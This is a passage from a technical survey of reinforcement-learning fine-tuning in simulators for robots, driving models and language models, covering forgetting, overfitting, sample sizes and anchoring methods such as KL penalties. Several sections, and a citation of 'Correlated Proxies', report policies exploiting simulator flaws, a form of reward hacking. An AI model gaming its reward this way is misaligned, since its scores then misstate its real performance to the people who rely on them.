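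The same formula applies to Fei and colleagues' carrot-placing robot, whose simulated success rose from 6.9% to 73.5%. Over a whole attempt, the divergence on simulated inputs must have been at least 1.0. If the policy had started at the 52% success rate it achieved with the real carrot, the minimum would have been 0.1. The higher minimum follows from the success rates, but it is an inference that the extra divergence caused the small drop with the real carrot.

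Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that distance matters for RL too. They modelled a policy as a mixture of two bell curves, one for old behaviour and one for new. RL preserved the old curve when the new target was nearby, but began to damage it when the target was far away.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse a similar mixture mathematically. When old and new behaviours don't overlap, a policy that gives the old behaviour a share β adds ln(1/(1−β)) to its loss in supervised training on new data. This is smallest when β is zero, so training removes the old behaviour entirely. They prove that RL preserves the old behaviour, but only if the training target already includes it. A simulator that doesn't reward careful pulls doesn't provide that target.

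RL in a weak simulator still strengthens what the policy already does, but the simulator determines which of those behaviours count as successes. In Yin and colleagues' work, robot policies trained on their own simulated attempts, and some still partly collapsed into actions that made no sense in reality. This is direct evidence that on-policy training doesn't always keep behaviour sensible, although the team didn't measure how much the policies had changed.

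Long training can also move a policy past the nearest solution. In the original drawer example, where all three methods work, continuing from 99% to 99.99% success cuts quick pulls from about 15% to 2%, even though they work as well as careful pulls. A reward for speed would add pressure to change. Yin and colleagues found that prolonged training could reduce real performance. Their policies may have moved past a nearer solution, but this is an inference because they didn't measure divergence.

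Finally, a policy can change little on simulated inputs and a lot on real ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a limit on forgetting that uses the old task's inputs instead of the new task's:

change in old-task score ≤ R √(HD/2)

Here R is the range of possible rewards, H is the number of steps, and D is the average divergence per step in situations that the old policy reaches on the old task. With R = 1, H = 100 and D = 0.0002, the score can change by at most 10 percentage points. A small divergence on the new task doesn't guarantee this limit unless the two tasks have similar inputs.

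In Luo and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty on new-task inputs didn't reliably reduce forgetting. For a robot trained in simulation, working from real camera images is the equivalent of the old task. Extending their finding to this case is an inference, but the mathematical limit applies there too. It also applies to a state coverage gap, where the policy may hardly change in situations it practises but change a great deal in those it doesn't reach.

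### Better than supervised training, worse than no training

Forgetting less than further supervised training doesn't mean forgetting nothing. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads both images and text, on five new tasks in sequence, including navigation and the analysis of financial charts. They then compared it with the original model on 11 established benchmarks:

| Model | Average on 11 established benchmarks |
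|---|---|
| Before the new training | 59.5% |
| After supervised training | 44.9% |
| After RL, three algorithms | 50.9–53.1% |

RL preserved 6 to 8 points more than supervised training but still left the model 6 to 9 points below where it started.

Whether this is a loss overall depends on what people use the model for. With GSPO, an RL algorithm related to GRPO, the average score on the five new tasks rose from 34.5% to 55.9%, while the average on the established benchmarks fell by 8.6 points. If those averages represent a user's work, the original model would be better for that user if older tasks made up more than about 71% of the work. Not training the model further would then be the best choice, even though RL would be better than supervised training on both kinds of task.

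## Finding out which cause is at work

The four causes need different remedies. For example, better simulated physics can stop a robot from relying on a grasp that works only in simulation, but it won't help a robot that has forgotten how to lift a cup. A lower score on the real robot doesn't show which cause is responsible, but several tests can narrow it down. Each test has to include the supervised policy, because a low score after RL is evidence of damage only if the supervised policy scored higher.

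### Tests that need only a computer

The easiest test uses inputs that already exist. A developer gives the policies from before and after RL the same recorded images or conversations and measures the KL divergence between their actions, separately for simulated and real inputs. Suppose a supervised policy pulls drawers carefully 70% of the time. After RL, it does so 10% of the time when the images are simulated and 68% of the time when they are real. The divergence is 0.79 on simulated inputs and 0.001 on real ones, so the new behavior is confined to simulated inputs. A large divergence on real inputs would show that RL has changed what the robot does in reality, but not whether the change is good or bad.

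A small average change can also hide a change at a decisive moment. Wołczyk and colleagues measured how likely a robot policy was to repeat its original actions as RL went on. After 100,000 steps, the policy still gave some of the correct actions a high probability, but its success rate had fallen to zero.

Running both policies in a second simulator takes more computing but no robot time. For each task, *UniLab* (2026) trained one policy in each of two physics engines and ran both policies in both engines, with 100 episodes per combination. Each policy kept the reward settings from its training engine, so a change in score had to come from the physics. *Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (2025) reports that the success rate of one policy for taking objects from people fell below 20% in a new engine, where it often missed the object or only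 partly grasped it.

Changing one thing at a time helps distinguish exploitation from overfitting. Putting the same drawer in a more accurate engine tests for exploitation, and putting a different drawer in the original engine tests for overfitting.

Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because two simulators can share an error. Suh and colleagues trained an assistant with a plain role-player. The assistant improved with unfamiliar simulated users, but people saw no improvement.

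A developer can test for forgetting by starting episodes from later states that an expert reached, as Wołczyk and colleagues did in NetHack. They also found that the agent got worse under plain RL on a level of box-pushing puzzles, which bring no immediate reward, partly because other strategies brought reward sooner. A low score from a later state can therefore reflect a change in strategy as well as a lost skill.

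Retesting older skills usually takes little work for a language model but much more for a robot. The tests need to be broad, since *CapTrack*, by Thede and colleagues, reports losses that a knowledge test alone would have missed.

### Tests in the real setting

Only real-world trials can establish that the policy has become worse. The basic test is to save several checkpoints during RL and measure each one, along with the initial supervised policy, in both the simulator and the real world. If both scores rise and the real-world score later falls, the policy may have begun to exploit the simulator or overfit to it. If the real-world score drops immediately and then recovers, forgetting or an ordinary early drop is more likely.

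Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *WEVO*, compared RL in two simulators on a walking humanoid robot. Their supervised policies had learned from 200 simulated demonstrations per task. One copy of each policy then trained in LEGS, the physics simulator that had produced the demonstrations. Another trained in a video world model that the team had adjusted using 20 real attempts per task. The table shows success over 20 real attempts:

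| Task | Supervised policy | After RL in LEGS | After RL in the video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a box | 40% | 30% | 85% |
| Carry a bottle to a basket on the floor | 20% | 0% | 75% |
| Move a basket with both hands | 10% | 0% | 65% |

In LEGS, successes fell from 14 in 60 attempts to 6 in 60 after RL. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 8% of the time, and each result comes from one training run, so the evidence for a loss is only suggestive. The evidence for the gains in the video model is much stronger.

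Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to the policy exploiting the remaining visual differences between LEGS and reality. Ordinary forgetting is less likely because RL left the original model frozen and trained only a correction to its actions. The result also shows that RL can worsen even a policy trained entirely on demonstrations from the same simulator.

The team also tracked the policies as they trained in the video model. The policies' success rose both in the video model and in reality, but in LEGS it barely changed on the two bottle tasks and fell on the basket task. A developer who relied on LEGS as a second simulator would have rejected policies that had improved by 45 to 55 points in reality.

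A more laborious test is to recreate the starting position of a successful simulated attempt and have the real robot repeat the recorded actions. If the drawer stays shut, the simulator may have been wrong about what those actions would do. *EVO-WAM* (2026) reports a version of this test that used a physics simulator in place of the real world. A vision-language model had judged 197 generated videos successful, but the same actions succeeded in the physics simulator in only 134 cases (68%).

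One failed replay is weak evidence. *R2S-Eval* (2026) describes the reverse test, repeating real attempts in a simulator. Tiny errors in an object's position changed the moment of contact and could turn a success into a failure, so the team allowed up to eight tries, with the object shifted by up to a centimetre in each direction. A better test is therefore to replay the supervised policy's simulated successes too and check whether the failure rate is higher after RL.

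Replay can also separate faulty physics from trouble with real images, because replayed actions don't depend on the camera. If the replayed actions open the real drawer but the policy fails from the same position, the simulated physics was probably good enough, and the problem is more likely to be in how the policy responds to real images.

### What each cause looks like

The table shows the results to expect when only one cause is present, compared with the supervised policy.

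| Test | Simulator bottleneck | Model exploitation | Environment overfitting | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real score during RL | Stalls, or falls as a useful habit fades | Often rises, then falls | Holds up in the training scene, falls in others | Often falls early, may recover |
| KL on real inputs | Large if a useful habit has gone | Large if the exploit carries over | Small if the habit stays in the simulator | Large on inputs absent from RL |
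| Same scene, different simulator | No worse, unless it includes the missing factor | Worse, unless it shares the error | No worse | No worse |
| New scenes, same simulator | No worse | Usually no worse | Worse | Usually no worse |
| Start from later states | No worse | No worse | No worse | Worse in unpractised states |
| Older skills | No worse | No worse | No worse | Worse |
| Real replay of simulated successes | Fails where the missing factor matters | Often fails | Works in a copy of the training scene | Works |

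Real cases can combine several causes. Suppose a robot has to open a drawer and lift out a cup. The simulated handle has too much friction, and each simulated attempt ends when the drawer opens. RL raises the simulated score from 60% to 95%, but the robot gets worse at the real task:

| Test | Supervised policy | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the real task | 63% | 30% |
| Opens the real drawer | 70% | 50% |
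| Lifts the real cup when the drawer starts open | 90% | 60% |
| Opens new drawers in the original simulator | 58% | 93% |
| Opens the drawer in a second simulator | 65% | 45% |
| Simulated openings that work when replayed on the real robot | 85% | 45% |

The robot copes well with new simulated drawers, so it hasn't overfitted to one drawer. It does worse in the second simulator, and openings that work in simulation often fail in reality, which suggests that it exploits the first simulator's friction. RL never involved lifting, so the robot's trouble with the cup needs another explanation, likely forgetting.

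Fixing only the friction would at best restore the opening rate to 70%, so the robot would complete 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of its attempts. Restoring only its lifting skill would give 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%. Both are well below the original 63%, so a developer who tried just one repair might wrongly reject the diagnosis.

Some patterns of results fit more than one cause even after all these tests. A policy that has forgotten how to handle real images and one that exploits flaws in simulated images can both fail on the real robot while their replayed actions succeed. Practice with real images might help in either case, so its success wouldn't identify the cause.

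It is also hard to tell whether a careful pull disappeared because the simulator didn't reward it or because the robot stopped practising it. Fei and colleagues' carrot result has this problem. The best test is to add the suspected missing factor to the simulator and repeat the RL, which requires another training run. If the careful pull now survives, the missing factor was probably responsible.

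### How many attempts are enough

The carrot-placing robot succeeded in 13 of 25 real attempts before RL and 11 of 25 after it. The difference is 8 percentage points, and its standard error, the typical size of a chance error, is

√(0.52 × 0.48/25 + 0.44 × 0.56/25) ≈ 0.14

or 14 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates p₁ and p₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, a developer needs about

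n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

attempts per policy. For 52% and 44%, n is about 608. At six minutes per attempt, testing both policies would take about 122 hours. Large differences need far fewer attempts. It takes about 90 per policy to distinguish 50% from 70%, and about 21 to distinguish 30% from 70%. With 25 attempts per policy, a test near the middle of the scale can reliably detect only differences of about 37 points or more.

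Robot researchers typically run 10 to 60 attempts per setting, according to *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025). If they add more attempts because the result is unclear, repeating an ordinary significance test as data comes in increases the risk of a false alarm. With five equally spaced checks, a nominal risk of 5% becomes about 14%. Snyder and colleagues developed a test that allows for repeated checks. The developer sets the acceptable risk and the maximum number of attempts in advance, then uses the test after each pair of attempts to decide whether to stop. It needed up to 32% fewer attempts than earlier methods of this kind. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to finer scores, such as partial progress on a task, which can reduce the number further.

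Starting both policies from the same positions also helps, because it removes differences caused by easy or hard starts. A pair in which both policies succeed or both fail gives no evidence about which is better, so the number of pairs needed depends on how often the outcomes differ. If they differ on 20% of starts, about 240 pairs are enough to detect the 8-point difference. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives a figure of 57 pairs for a 20-point difference. Pairing helps less if small errors in placing the objects make the outcomes unpredictable.

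More attempts reduce the uncertainty about one trained policy, but they don't show whether the training method would produce the same result again. Training runs differ in their random seeds, the numbers that determine chance events such as the order of the data. *PhySA* (2026) reports that a method for making a simulated humanoid move more smoothly reduced joint acceleration by 59.5% in one run. In a replication with three runs, the average reduction was 7.2%, which could easily be due to chance.

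A developer deciding whether RL in a certain simulator is a good idea needs to test several training runs, while one deciding whether to release a specific policy needs many attempts with that policy. Suppose success rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 10 points around an average of 50%. Testing one run 600 times estimates that average with a standard error of 10.2 points. Testing five runs 120 times each takes the same number of attempts and cuts the standard error to 4.9 points.

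### Judging a simulator before training

Before starting RL, a developer can test a set of existing policies in the simulator and in reality. Developers usually compare the two sets of scores using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the scores plotted against each other lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues ran this test on nine navigation policies trained by RL in the Habitat simulator. They scanned a real room with cardboard obstacles, rebuilt it in Habitat, and ran each policy from the same starting points in both. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. In simulation, nearly every policy reached its goal almost every time, but real success rates varied widely.

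One reason was that the simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, while the real robot stopped. The policies had learned to use the sliding as a shortcut. When Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off, the correlation rose to 0.844. This figure is probably too high because they chose the simulator settings that gave the highest correlation for the same nine policies. Even without that problem, the 95% confidence interval with nine policies is roughly 0.41 to 0.97.

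Yin and colleagues tested the play-trained video model in *PlayWorld* with 18 policies, all trained by imitation on demonstrations that varied in number and quality. They ran each policy 20 times on the real robot and 50 times in the video model, and the two sets of success rates had a correlation of 0.88. The confidence interval is about 0.69 to 0.95 if the policies are treated as independent. The model also predicted the mix of failures fairly well for the policies they examined, which is useful because a simulator can match a success rate for the wrong reasons. In *X2Real* (2026), for example, a policy succeeded at one task 100% of the time in reality and 80% in simulation, but it did the task differently in each.

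A high correlation doesn't require accurate success rates. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a video model's predicted rates for eight versions of a robot policy were too low but still correlated strongly with the real results. Such a simulator can be good enough for choosing between policies. Errors that grow with a policy's skill are more harmful. *PrimeSim* (2026) describes a world model whose predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with results from another simulator, not a real robot. The model underrated the three best of eight policies by 12 to 18 points and put several policies in the wrong order.

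*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) therefore proposes a measure called mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, it finds the largest difference in real scores between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it. It then averages these differences over all policies, so a perfect ranking gives zero. Suppose three policies score 40%, 60% and 80% in reality but 30%, 20% and 70% in simulation. The simulator reverses the first two, whose real scores are 20 points apart, so the measure is (20 + 20 + 0)/3, or about 13 points.

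The correlation between real and simulated results also depends on what is compared. *WoVR+* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 across six combinations of three tasks and two policies, with 120 real and 120 simulated attempts for each. Such a correlation can come mostly from differences between tasks, since an easy task tends to be easy in both settings. It could be high even if the worse policy did better in simulation on every task.

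A learned simulator can also be unsuitable for RL even if it predicts recorded data accurately. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes learned simulators that were accurate on held-out data from a physics engine. A policy that walked well in the engine fell in 15.5% of episodes in one of these simulators, and policies trained in simulators of this kind did not walk. The simulators had trained on only about a tenth to a fifth of the available data, so longer training might have helped. Running a policy that is known to work takes little compute and can catch such a problem before RL begins.

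### Why a good correlation may not survive training

Suppose each policy has some skill s and relies to some extent, e, on a false grasp that works only in simulation. Its real score is s − e and its simulated score is s + e. Among the existing policies, s and e vary independently, with standard deviations of 20 and 5 points. The correlation between simulated and real scores is then

(20² − 5²) / (20² + 5²) = 0.88

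which looks reassuring. RL then adds 5 points of skill and 15 points of reliance on the false grasp. The simulated score rises by 20 points and the real score falls by 10.

The correlation was high because the existing policies differed mainly in skill. None had trained in the simulator, so none had learned to depend on its errors. RL rewards skill and the false grasp equally, and the false grasp may be easier to improve.

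*Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes a similar argument about reward hacking. Even if a substitute reward correlates with the true one in the situations that a starting policy visits, optimising the substitute can still produce a policy that earns less true reward than the starting policy. This can happen because the correlation may not hold in situations that the starting policy rarely visits.

A better test includes policies already trained with RL in the simulator. Kadian and colleagues' test could expose the sliding because their policies had learned to use it. In *Beyond Imitation*, Shi and colleagues tracked π0.5 during RL on two tasks and found that real success generally rose with simulated success, though not perfectly. They kept real demonstrations in the training, so the result may not hold for RL without them. *Physical AI* (2026) advises developers to recheck the agreement between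 simulated and real results whenever the policies or conditions change.

### When a held-out test is too easy to pass

Developers often test a policy on problems that they kept out of training, but this reveals little if those problems are almost the same as the training ones. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, propose a check called the Oracle Performance Gap. They train one copy of a model on a benchmark's training problems and another, the oracle, directly on its test problems. If the two copies score P_train and P_oracle on the test, the gap is

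(P_oracle − P_train) / P_oracle

A large gap means that training on the test problems gives a clear advantage. With RL, the gap was close to zero, ranging from −0.8% to 1.1% across four benchmarks and two model sizes. On the maths benchmark MATH, for example, Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.8% before RL, 74.04% after RL on the training problems and 74.00% after RL on the test problems.

The gap was 5% to 36% with supervised training, but that comparison is less controlled because the copies trained on the training problems learned from worked solutions, while the oracles learned from plain answers. On MATH, the larger supervised oracle scored 64.2%, below the original model.

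Chen and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks' training and test problems are too alike to measure how well RL generalises. The model may instead have learned general skills from RL and memorised few answers. The gap alone is consistent with both explanations, so the team ran three stress tests.

The first test varied difficulty. Five copies of a model each trained on one level of MATH, and their average scores across all levels were nearly identical, at 78.6% to 80.1%. On the easiest level, the copy trained on that level beat the average of the others by 2.6 points, but on the hardest level the lead was 9.1 points. Part of that lead may be memorisation, because the test included the problems each copy had trained on.

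For the second test, the team trained models on 2,000 similar problems and tested them on five groups of problems, each less like the training problems than the last. The 7-billion-parameter model's gain over its starting point shrank from 7.25 points on the closest group to 1.25 on the fourth, and became a loss of 2.5 points on the most distant. Each group had only 80 problems, so that loss is a difference of two problems. The steady decline across the groups, which also appeared in a smaller model, is better evidence of overfitting than the final loss.

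The third test replaced a familiar rule with a false one, such as a new order of operations, and asked the models to apply it. The larger model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems but only 41.2% on problems with a false rule. The comparison doesn't include the model before RL, so it can't show whether RL caused the weakness.

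## Anchoring the policy to what it learned from data

A developer who finds after RL that the model has become worse can only repair it or discard the run. Many developers therefore use an anchor from the start, which is any term or constraint that limits how far RL can move the policy from what it learned in supervised training. The best-known anchor is a penalty on KL divergence, and its effect on the final policy follows from a short calculation.

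### What a KL penalty does

Let π₀ be the supervised policy and r(y) the simulated reward for action y. With the penalty, RL maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β D(π, π₀)

where β sets the price of moving away from π₀. Writing out the divergence and collecting terms gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / [π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β)] )

The numbers in square brackets don't add up to 1, but dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a policy:

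π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of π*, the objective is

J(π) = β ln Z − β D(π, π*)

The first term is the same for every π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. Each action's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β). Lambert's *Lecture 10* gives the same result for language models, where y is a whole reply.

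Suppose a robot pulls a drawer handle properly with probability 0.9, for an average simulated reward of 0.8. With probability 0.1 it presses on a corner of the drawer, which always opens the drawer in the simulator and earns a reward of 1. The pull works equally well in reality. The table shows what happens if the press is a quirk of the simulator that never works on a real drawer, and what happens if it really is the better method:

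| β | Probability of pressing | Real success if pressing never works | Real success if pressing always works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.10 | 72% | 82% |
| 1 | 0.12 | 70% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 44% | 89% |
| 0.02 | over 0.99 | about 0% | about 100% |

A strong penalty protects the robot from the quirk but prevents almost all of the real improvement. The formula contains only simulated rewards, which are identical in the two cases, so no value of β works well in both. Moving probability from pulling to pressing gains 0.2 per unit of probability moved if pressing works and loses 0.8 if it doesn't. The developer can therefore expect a net gain only if they are more than 80% sure that pressing works on real drawers.

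The penalty holds back rare actions more than common ones. Pressing becomes more likely than pulling when its reward exceeds that of pulling by more than β ln(p/q), where p and q are the supervised policy's probabilities of pulling and pressing. In the example, this happens when β falls below 0.091. If the supervised policy had pressed only one time in a million, β would have to fall below about 0.014. A KL penalty therefore most strongly suppresses behaviour that the supervised policy almost never shows, whether that behaviour is bizarre or good.

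### Kinds of anchor

Other anchors hold different things in place:

| Anchor | What it preserves | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty on visited states | Old behaviour in situations the new policy reaches | A copy of the old policy | Preserves bad behaviour too, and doesn't cover situations the policy never reaches |
| Imitation loss on stored data | Behaviour in recorded situations | The recordings | Gives no direct protection elsewhere |
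| Elastic weight consolidation | Weights that mattered for old behaviour | The old weights and a sensitivity estimate for each | Controls behaviour only indirectly |
| Frozen base with a small added policy | The whole original network | An extra network at deployment | A bad correction can spoil a good action |
| Low-rank updates | Most of the possible directions of change | Nothing extra | Restricts the form of a change, not its effect |
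| Weight averaging | Part of the old weights, after RL has finished | Both sets of weights | Two good networks can average to a bad one |

Kickstarting is a KL penalty on visited states that uses D(π₀, π), with the old policy first. This order penalises a policy more heavily than the reverse order does for abandoning an action it used to take. If a policy used two actions equally often and RL cuts one of them to 1%, the divergence is 1.61 in this order and 0.64 in the other. An imitation loss can use the same formula, averaged over stored states instead of visited ones, or it can train the policy to repeat recorded actions.

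Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds the penalty

Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

where θᵢ⁰ is the old value of weight i and Fᵢ estimates how strongly the old behaviour depends on it. Moving a weight by 0.1 costs 1 if F is 100, but only 0.01 if F is 1.

Hu and colleagues used low-rank updates, such as LoRA, as part of their method for training a large robot model, which forgot almost nothing. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank-32 correction has 262,144 trainable numbers, or 1.6% as many as the full matrix. Saito and colleagues also got good results by freezing the original model and adding a small network to correct it. But the humanoid robot that seemed to get worse after RL in the LEGS simulator also had a frozen base, so freezing the base doesn't guarantee that RL won't make a policy worse.

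In weight averaging, the developer combines the old weights θ₀ and the new weights θ₁ after training as (1−α)θ₀ + αθ₁, and can test several values of α without another RL run. In a simple policy with one adjustable weight per action, this has exactly the same effect as a stronger KL penalty. For example, averaging the supervised policy with the policy for β = 0.1 at α = 0.5 gives the policy for β = 0.2, and lowers the probability of pressing from 0.45 to 0.23. This equivalence does not hold in a deep network, so the developer has to test the averaged policy separately.

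### Why the best anchor changed between games

Wołczyk and colleagues compared several anchors on the same tasks. In NetHack, where the supervised policy scored 5,218 points, the final scores were:

| Method | Score | Average deepest dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RL | 647 | 1.02 |
| RL with EWC | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| RL with imitation of stored games | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| RL with kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |

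Kickstarting suited NetHack because the supervised policy was a slightly flawed copy of an expert at the whole game (an imperfect cloning gap). It was a sensible guide nearly everywhere the agent went, and the penalty for departing from it still applied as the agent got deeper into the dungeon.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to imitation. The weight on the kickstarting penalty was multiplied by 0.99998 at each training step, which halves it about every 35,000 steps, while the weight on the imitation loss stayed constant. Part of kickstarting's lead may therefore come from the weakening penalty, which left the new policy freer to improve on the old one.

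Within NetHack, kickstarting also had trouble preserving skill at the box-pushing puzzles, because the penalty applied only to situations the agent reached, and it didn't reach the puzzles early in training. Imitating stored games kept the agent practicing the puzzles throughout training.

Kickstarting failed completely in Montezuma's Revenge and the four-stage robot task, where the early states were new to the policy (a state coverage gap). The robot had never used a hammer, so its old behaviour at the hammering stage was arbitrary, and kickstarting penalised it for doing anything else. The imitation loss applied only to the stages the robot had mastered, which left it free to learn hammering. EWC also beat plain RL on the robot task, but by less than imitation did.

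A weak simulator can create the same problem. Before RL, Fei and colleagues' carrot-placing policy worked far better on the real robot than in the simulator, so kickstarting on simulated images would have kept it close to behaviour that mostly failed in simulation. An imitation loss on real recordings would have preserved the policy's behaviour on real images while letting its behaviour on simulated images change freely.

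### RL in simulation with real demonstrations

Shi and colleagues used an anchor of this kind in their method, RL-Co. After supervised training on real and simulated demonstrations, the policy trains in the simulator on the combined loss

L = L_RL + λ L_real

where L_RL is the usual RL loss, L_real measures how poorly the policy reproduces the real demonstrations, and λ is the strength of the anchor. These are the success rates on a real robot arm:

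| Task | OpenVLA, supervised | OpenVLA, RL-Co | π0.5, supervised | π0.5, RL-Co |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 23.4% | 57.8% | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Push the named cube | 51.7% | 68.3% | 10.0% | 18.3% |
| Open drawer | 0% | 35.0% | 10.0% | 65.0% |
| Close drawer | 85.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Average | 40.0% | 64.0% | 45.9% | 66.1% |

The average gains of 24 and 20 points are relative to supervised training on the same mixture of real and simulated demonstrations. Supervised training on the real demonstrations alone averaged 9.1% for OpenVLA and 26.7% for π0.5, and RL-Co beat that baseline by 55 and 39 points, respectively. All eight results improved, which is strong evidence of a general benefit, but each comes from one trained policy and 20 to 64 attempts. On a harder task, fitting a peg into a hole with a clearance of 2.5 mm, RL-Co raised π0.5's success rate from 32.5% to 42.5%.

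Shi and colleagues compared several other ways of training π0.5 on the pick-and-place task:

| Training | Real success |
|---|---|
| RL-Co | 81.3% |
| Supervised, with real demonstrations and 2,000 attempts by a simulated expert | 75.0% |
| Supervised, with real and simulated demonstrations | 68.8% |
| Supervised, with real demonstrations and 1,000 visually altered copies | 67.2% |
| Simulation only, with heavy visual randomisation | 10.9% |
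| Simulation only | 6.3% |
| RL-Co without the first supervised stage | 0% |

Real data made the largest difference. Heavy domain randomisation, with 21 tabletop textures and 21 backgrounds, was a poor substitute for real recordings. Removing the real demonstrations from either stage alone also lowered success.

In π0.5, RL trained only the part of the network that produces movements and left the vision and language part frozen. Real demonstrations still mattered, so restricting which weights could change was not enough to preserve the robot's performance on real images.

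For some tasks, the robot may need only better examples to copy, rather than RL. A separate expert, trained by RL in the simulator, produced the 2,000 attempts in the table's second row. Copying them did almost as well as RL-Co, and with so few tests the 6-point difference could be chance. The gap was much larger for opening a drawer. Supervised training on 160,000 simulated steps from an RL-trained policy, plus the 20 real demonstrations, reached 20%, compared with 65% for RL-Co. On this contact-heavy task, the policy seems to have needed to learn from its own mistakes.

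RL-Co also needed less real data. With 20 real demonstrations of drawer opening, it beat supervised training on 200. Collecting the 200 demonstrations took about two working days. Building the simulator, which all four tasks shared, took about one working day. Generating data and running RL for the drawer task took 11 hours of unattended computing.

### Safe driving and human driving

Developers of driving systems have a lot of data on human driving, and they need cars to avoid collisions while behaving as other drivers expect. Studies of driving therefore often measure both safety and human-likeness, which makes it easier to see what is lost when the anchor is too weak or too strong.

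In an early large-scale example, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained driving policies on more than 100,000 miles of Waymo's recordings from San Francisco. Their method, BC-SAC, combined an imitation loss with a reward for keeping clear of other vehicles and the road's edge. It applied both from the beginning instead of adding RL to a finished supervised policy. They compared it with simple imitation, with pure RL, and with MGAIL, which trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its driving from a person's. The table shows the share of ten-second simulated drives with a collision or a departure from the road, after training on the hardest tenth of the data:

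| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple imitation | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Pure RL | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| Imitation plus RL | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

In the hardest scenes, the combination failed 38% less often than MGAIL. Over all scenes, MGAIL failed slightly less often and covered more of the route. When both trained on the full dataset, MGAIL's lead over all scenes grew, with a failure rate of 2.48% against 3.35% for the combination. RL helped mainly where human examples were scarce. The safety reward also reduced the car's forward progress, but a small extra reward for progress corrected much of this without greatly increasing failures.

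The simulator replayed the other cars from recordings, so they couldn't react. Lu and colleagues classified 40 failures each for the combined policy and MGAIL, the two leading methods. In 15 of the combined policy's failures and 6 of MGAIL's, the simulated car departed from the recorded drive and was then hit by another car, whose driver might have braked on a real road. These failures may make the combined policy look worse than it would be on a road, but training with replayed traffic also gave it no practice with drivers who respond.

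Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*, trained models of the surrounding traffic instead, and added RL after supervised training. They put the anchor into the reward. At each moment, a simulated road user lost points for its distance from where the real one had been, and lost more for a collision. The scores below measure how well the simulated traffic matched recorded traffic, with higher scores being better:

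| Measure | Supervised | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0.673 | 0.877 |
| Staying on the road | 0.655 | 0.825 |
| Speed | 0.439 | 0.433 |
| Acceleration | 0.241 | 0.220 |
| Turning speed | 0.502 | 0.455 |
| Overall | 0.549 | 0.608 |

RL greatly improved safety and made the details of movement slightly less humanlike. In a smaller version of the model, supervised training alone scored 0.490 overall, RL alone 0.320 and the two together 0.597. Peng and colleagues also varied the collision penalty in this smaller model. Raising it from 0 to 2 improved the collision score from 0.834 to 0.863, but at a penalty of 10 the score fell to 0.831, and the average distance from the recorded paths grew from 2.4 to 3.1 metres. They suggest that collisions are too rare and noisy a signal to guide training when the collision penalty dominates the reward.

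*Analyzing Closed-loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models* (Bitzer, Cimurs and colleagues) found a similar trade-off on German motorway junctions. The researchers added a collision penalty to their best imitation method and trained each version five times. The share of cars in a collision fell from 0.35% to 0.17%, but time spent off the road rose from 0.36% to 1.49%. Speeds and accelerations also matched human driving less well. The penalty was a differentiable loss, so this was not RL in the usual sense, but it rewards the same behaviour.

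The effect of the penalty also depended on the simulator. When one version of the model controlled every car during training, the penalty lowered the share of cars in collisions from 0.39% to 0.17%. When that version trained among replayed cars and was then tested in a scene where it controlled every car, the penalty raised the share from 0.65% to 1.28%. A policy can learn to avoid cars that follow fixed paths in ways that cause accidents among cars that react. But another of Bitzer and colleagues' methods had fewer collisions with the penalty in the same test.

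Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop*, aim for a policy that diverges as little as possible from human driving while never hitting anything or leaving the road. The standard way to solve such a problem is to turn the safety condition into a penalty, which gives an imitation loss plus λ times an RL loss. Here λ sets the strength of the safety rule rather than the strength of the anchor. The imitation loss applies only to recorded drives, while the RL loss also applies to staged emergencies, such as a car cutting in, for which no human recording exists. On unseen scenes of both kinds, this method had the best trade-off between infractions and realism among those that Zhang and colleagues compared.

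### How strong the anchor should be

A good strength for one task can be wrong for another. For π0.5, Shi and colleagues used λ = 1 for opening a drawer and 0.1 for closing one, and for OpenVLA they used values from 0.01 to 0.1. The right strength also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β.

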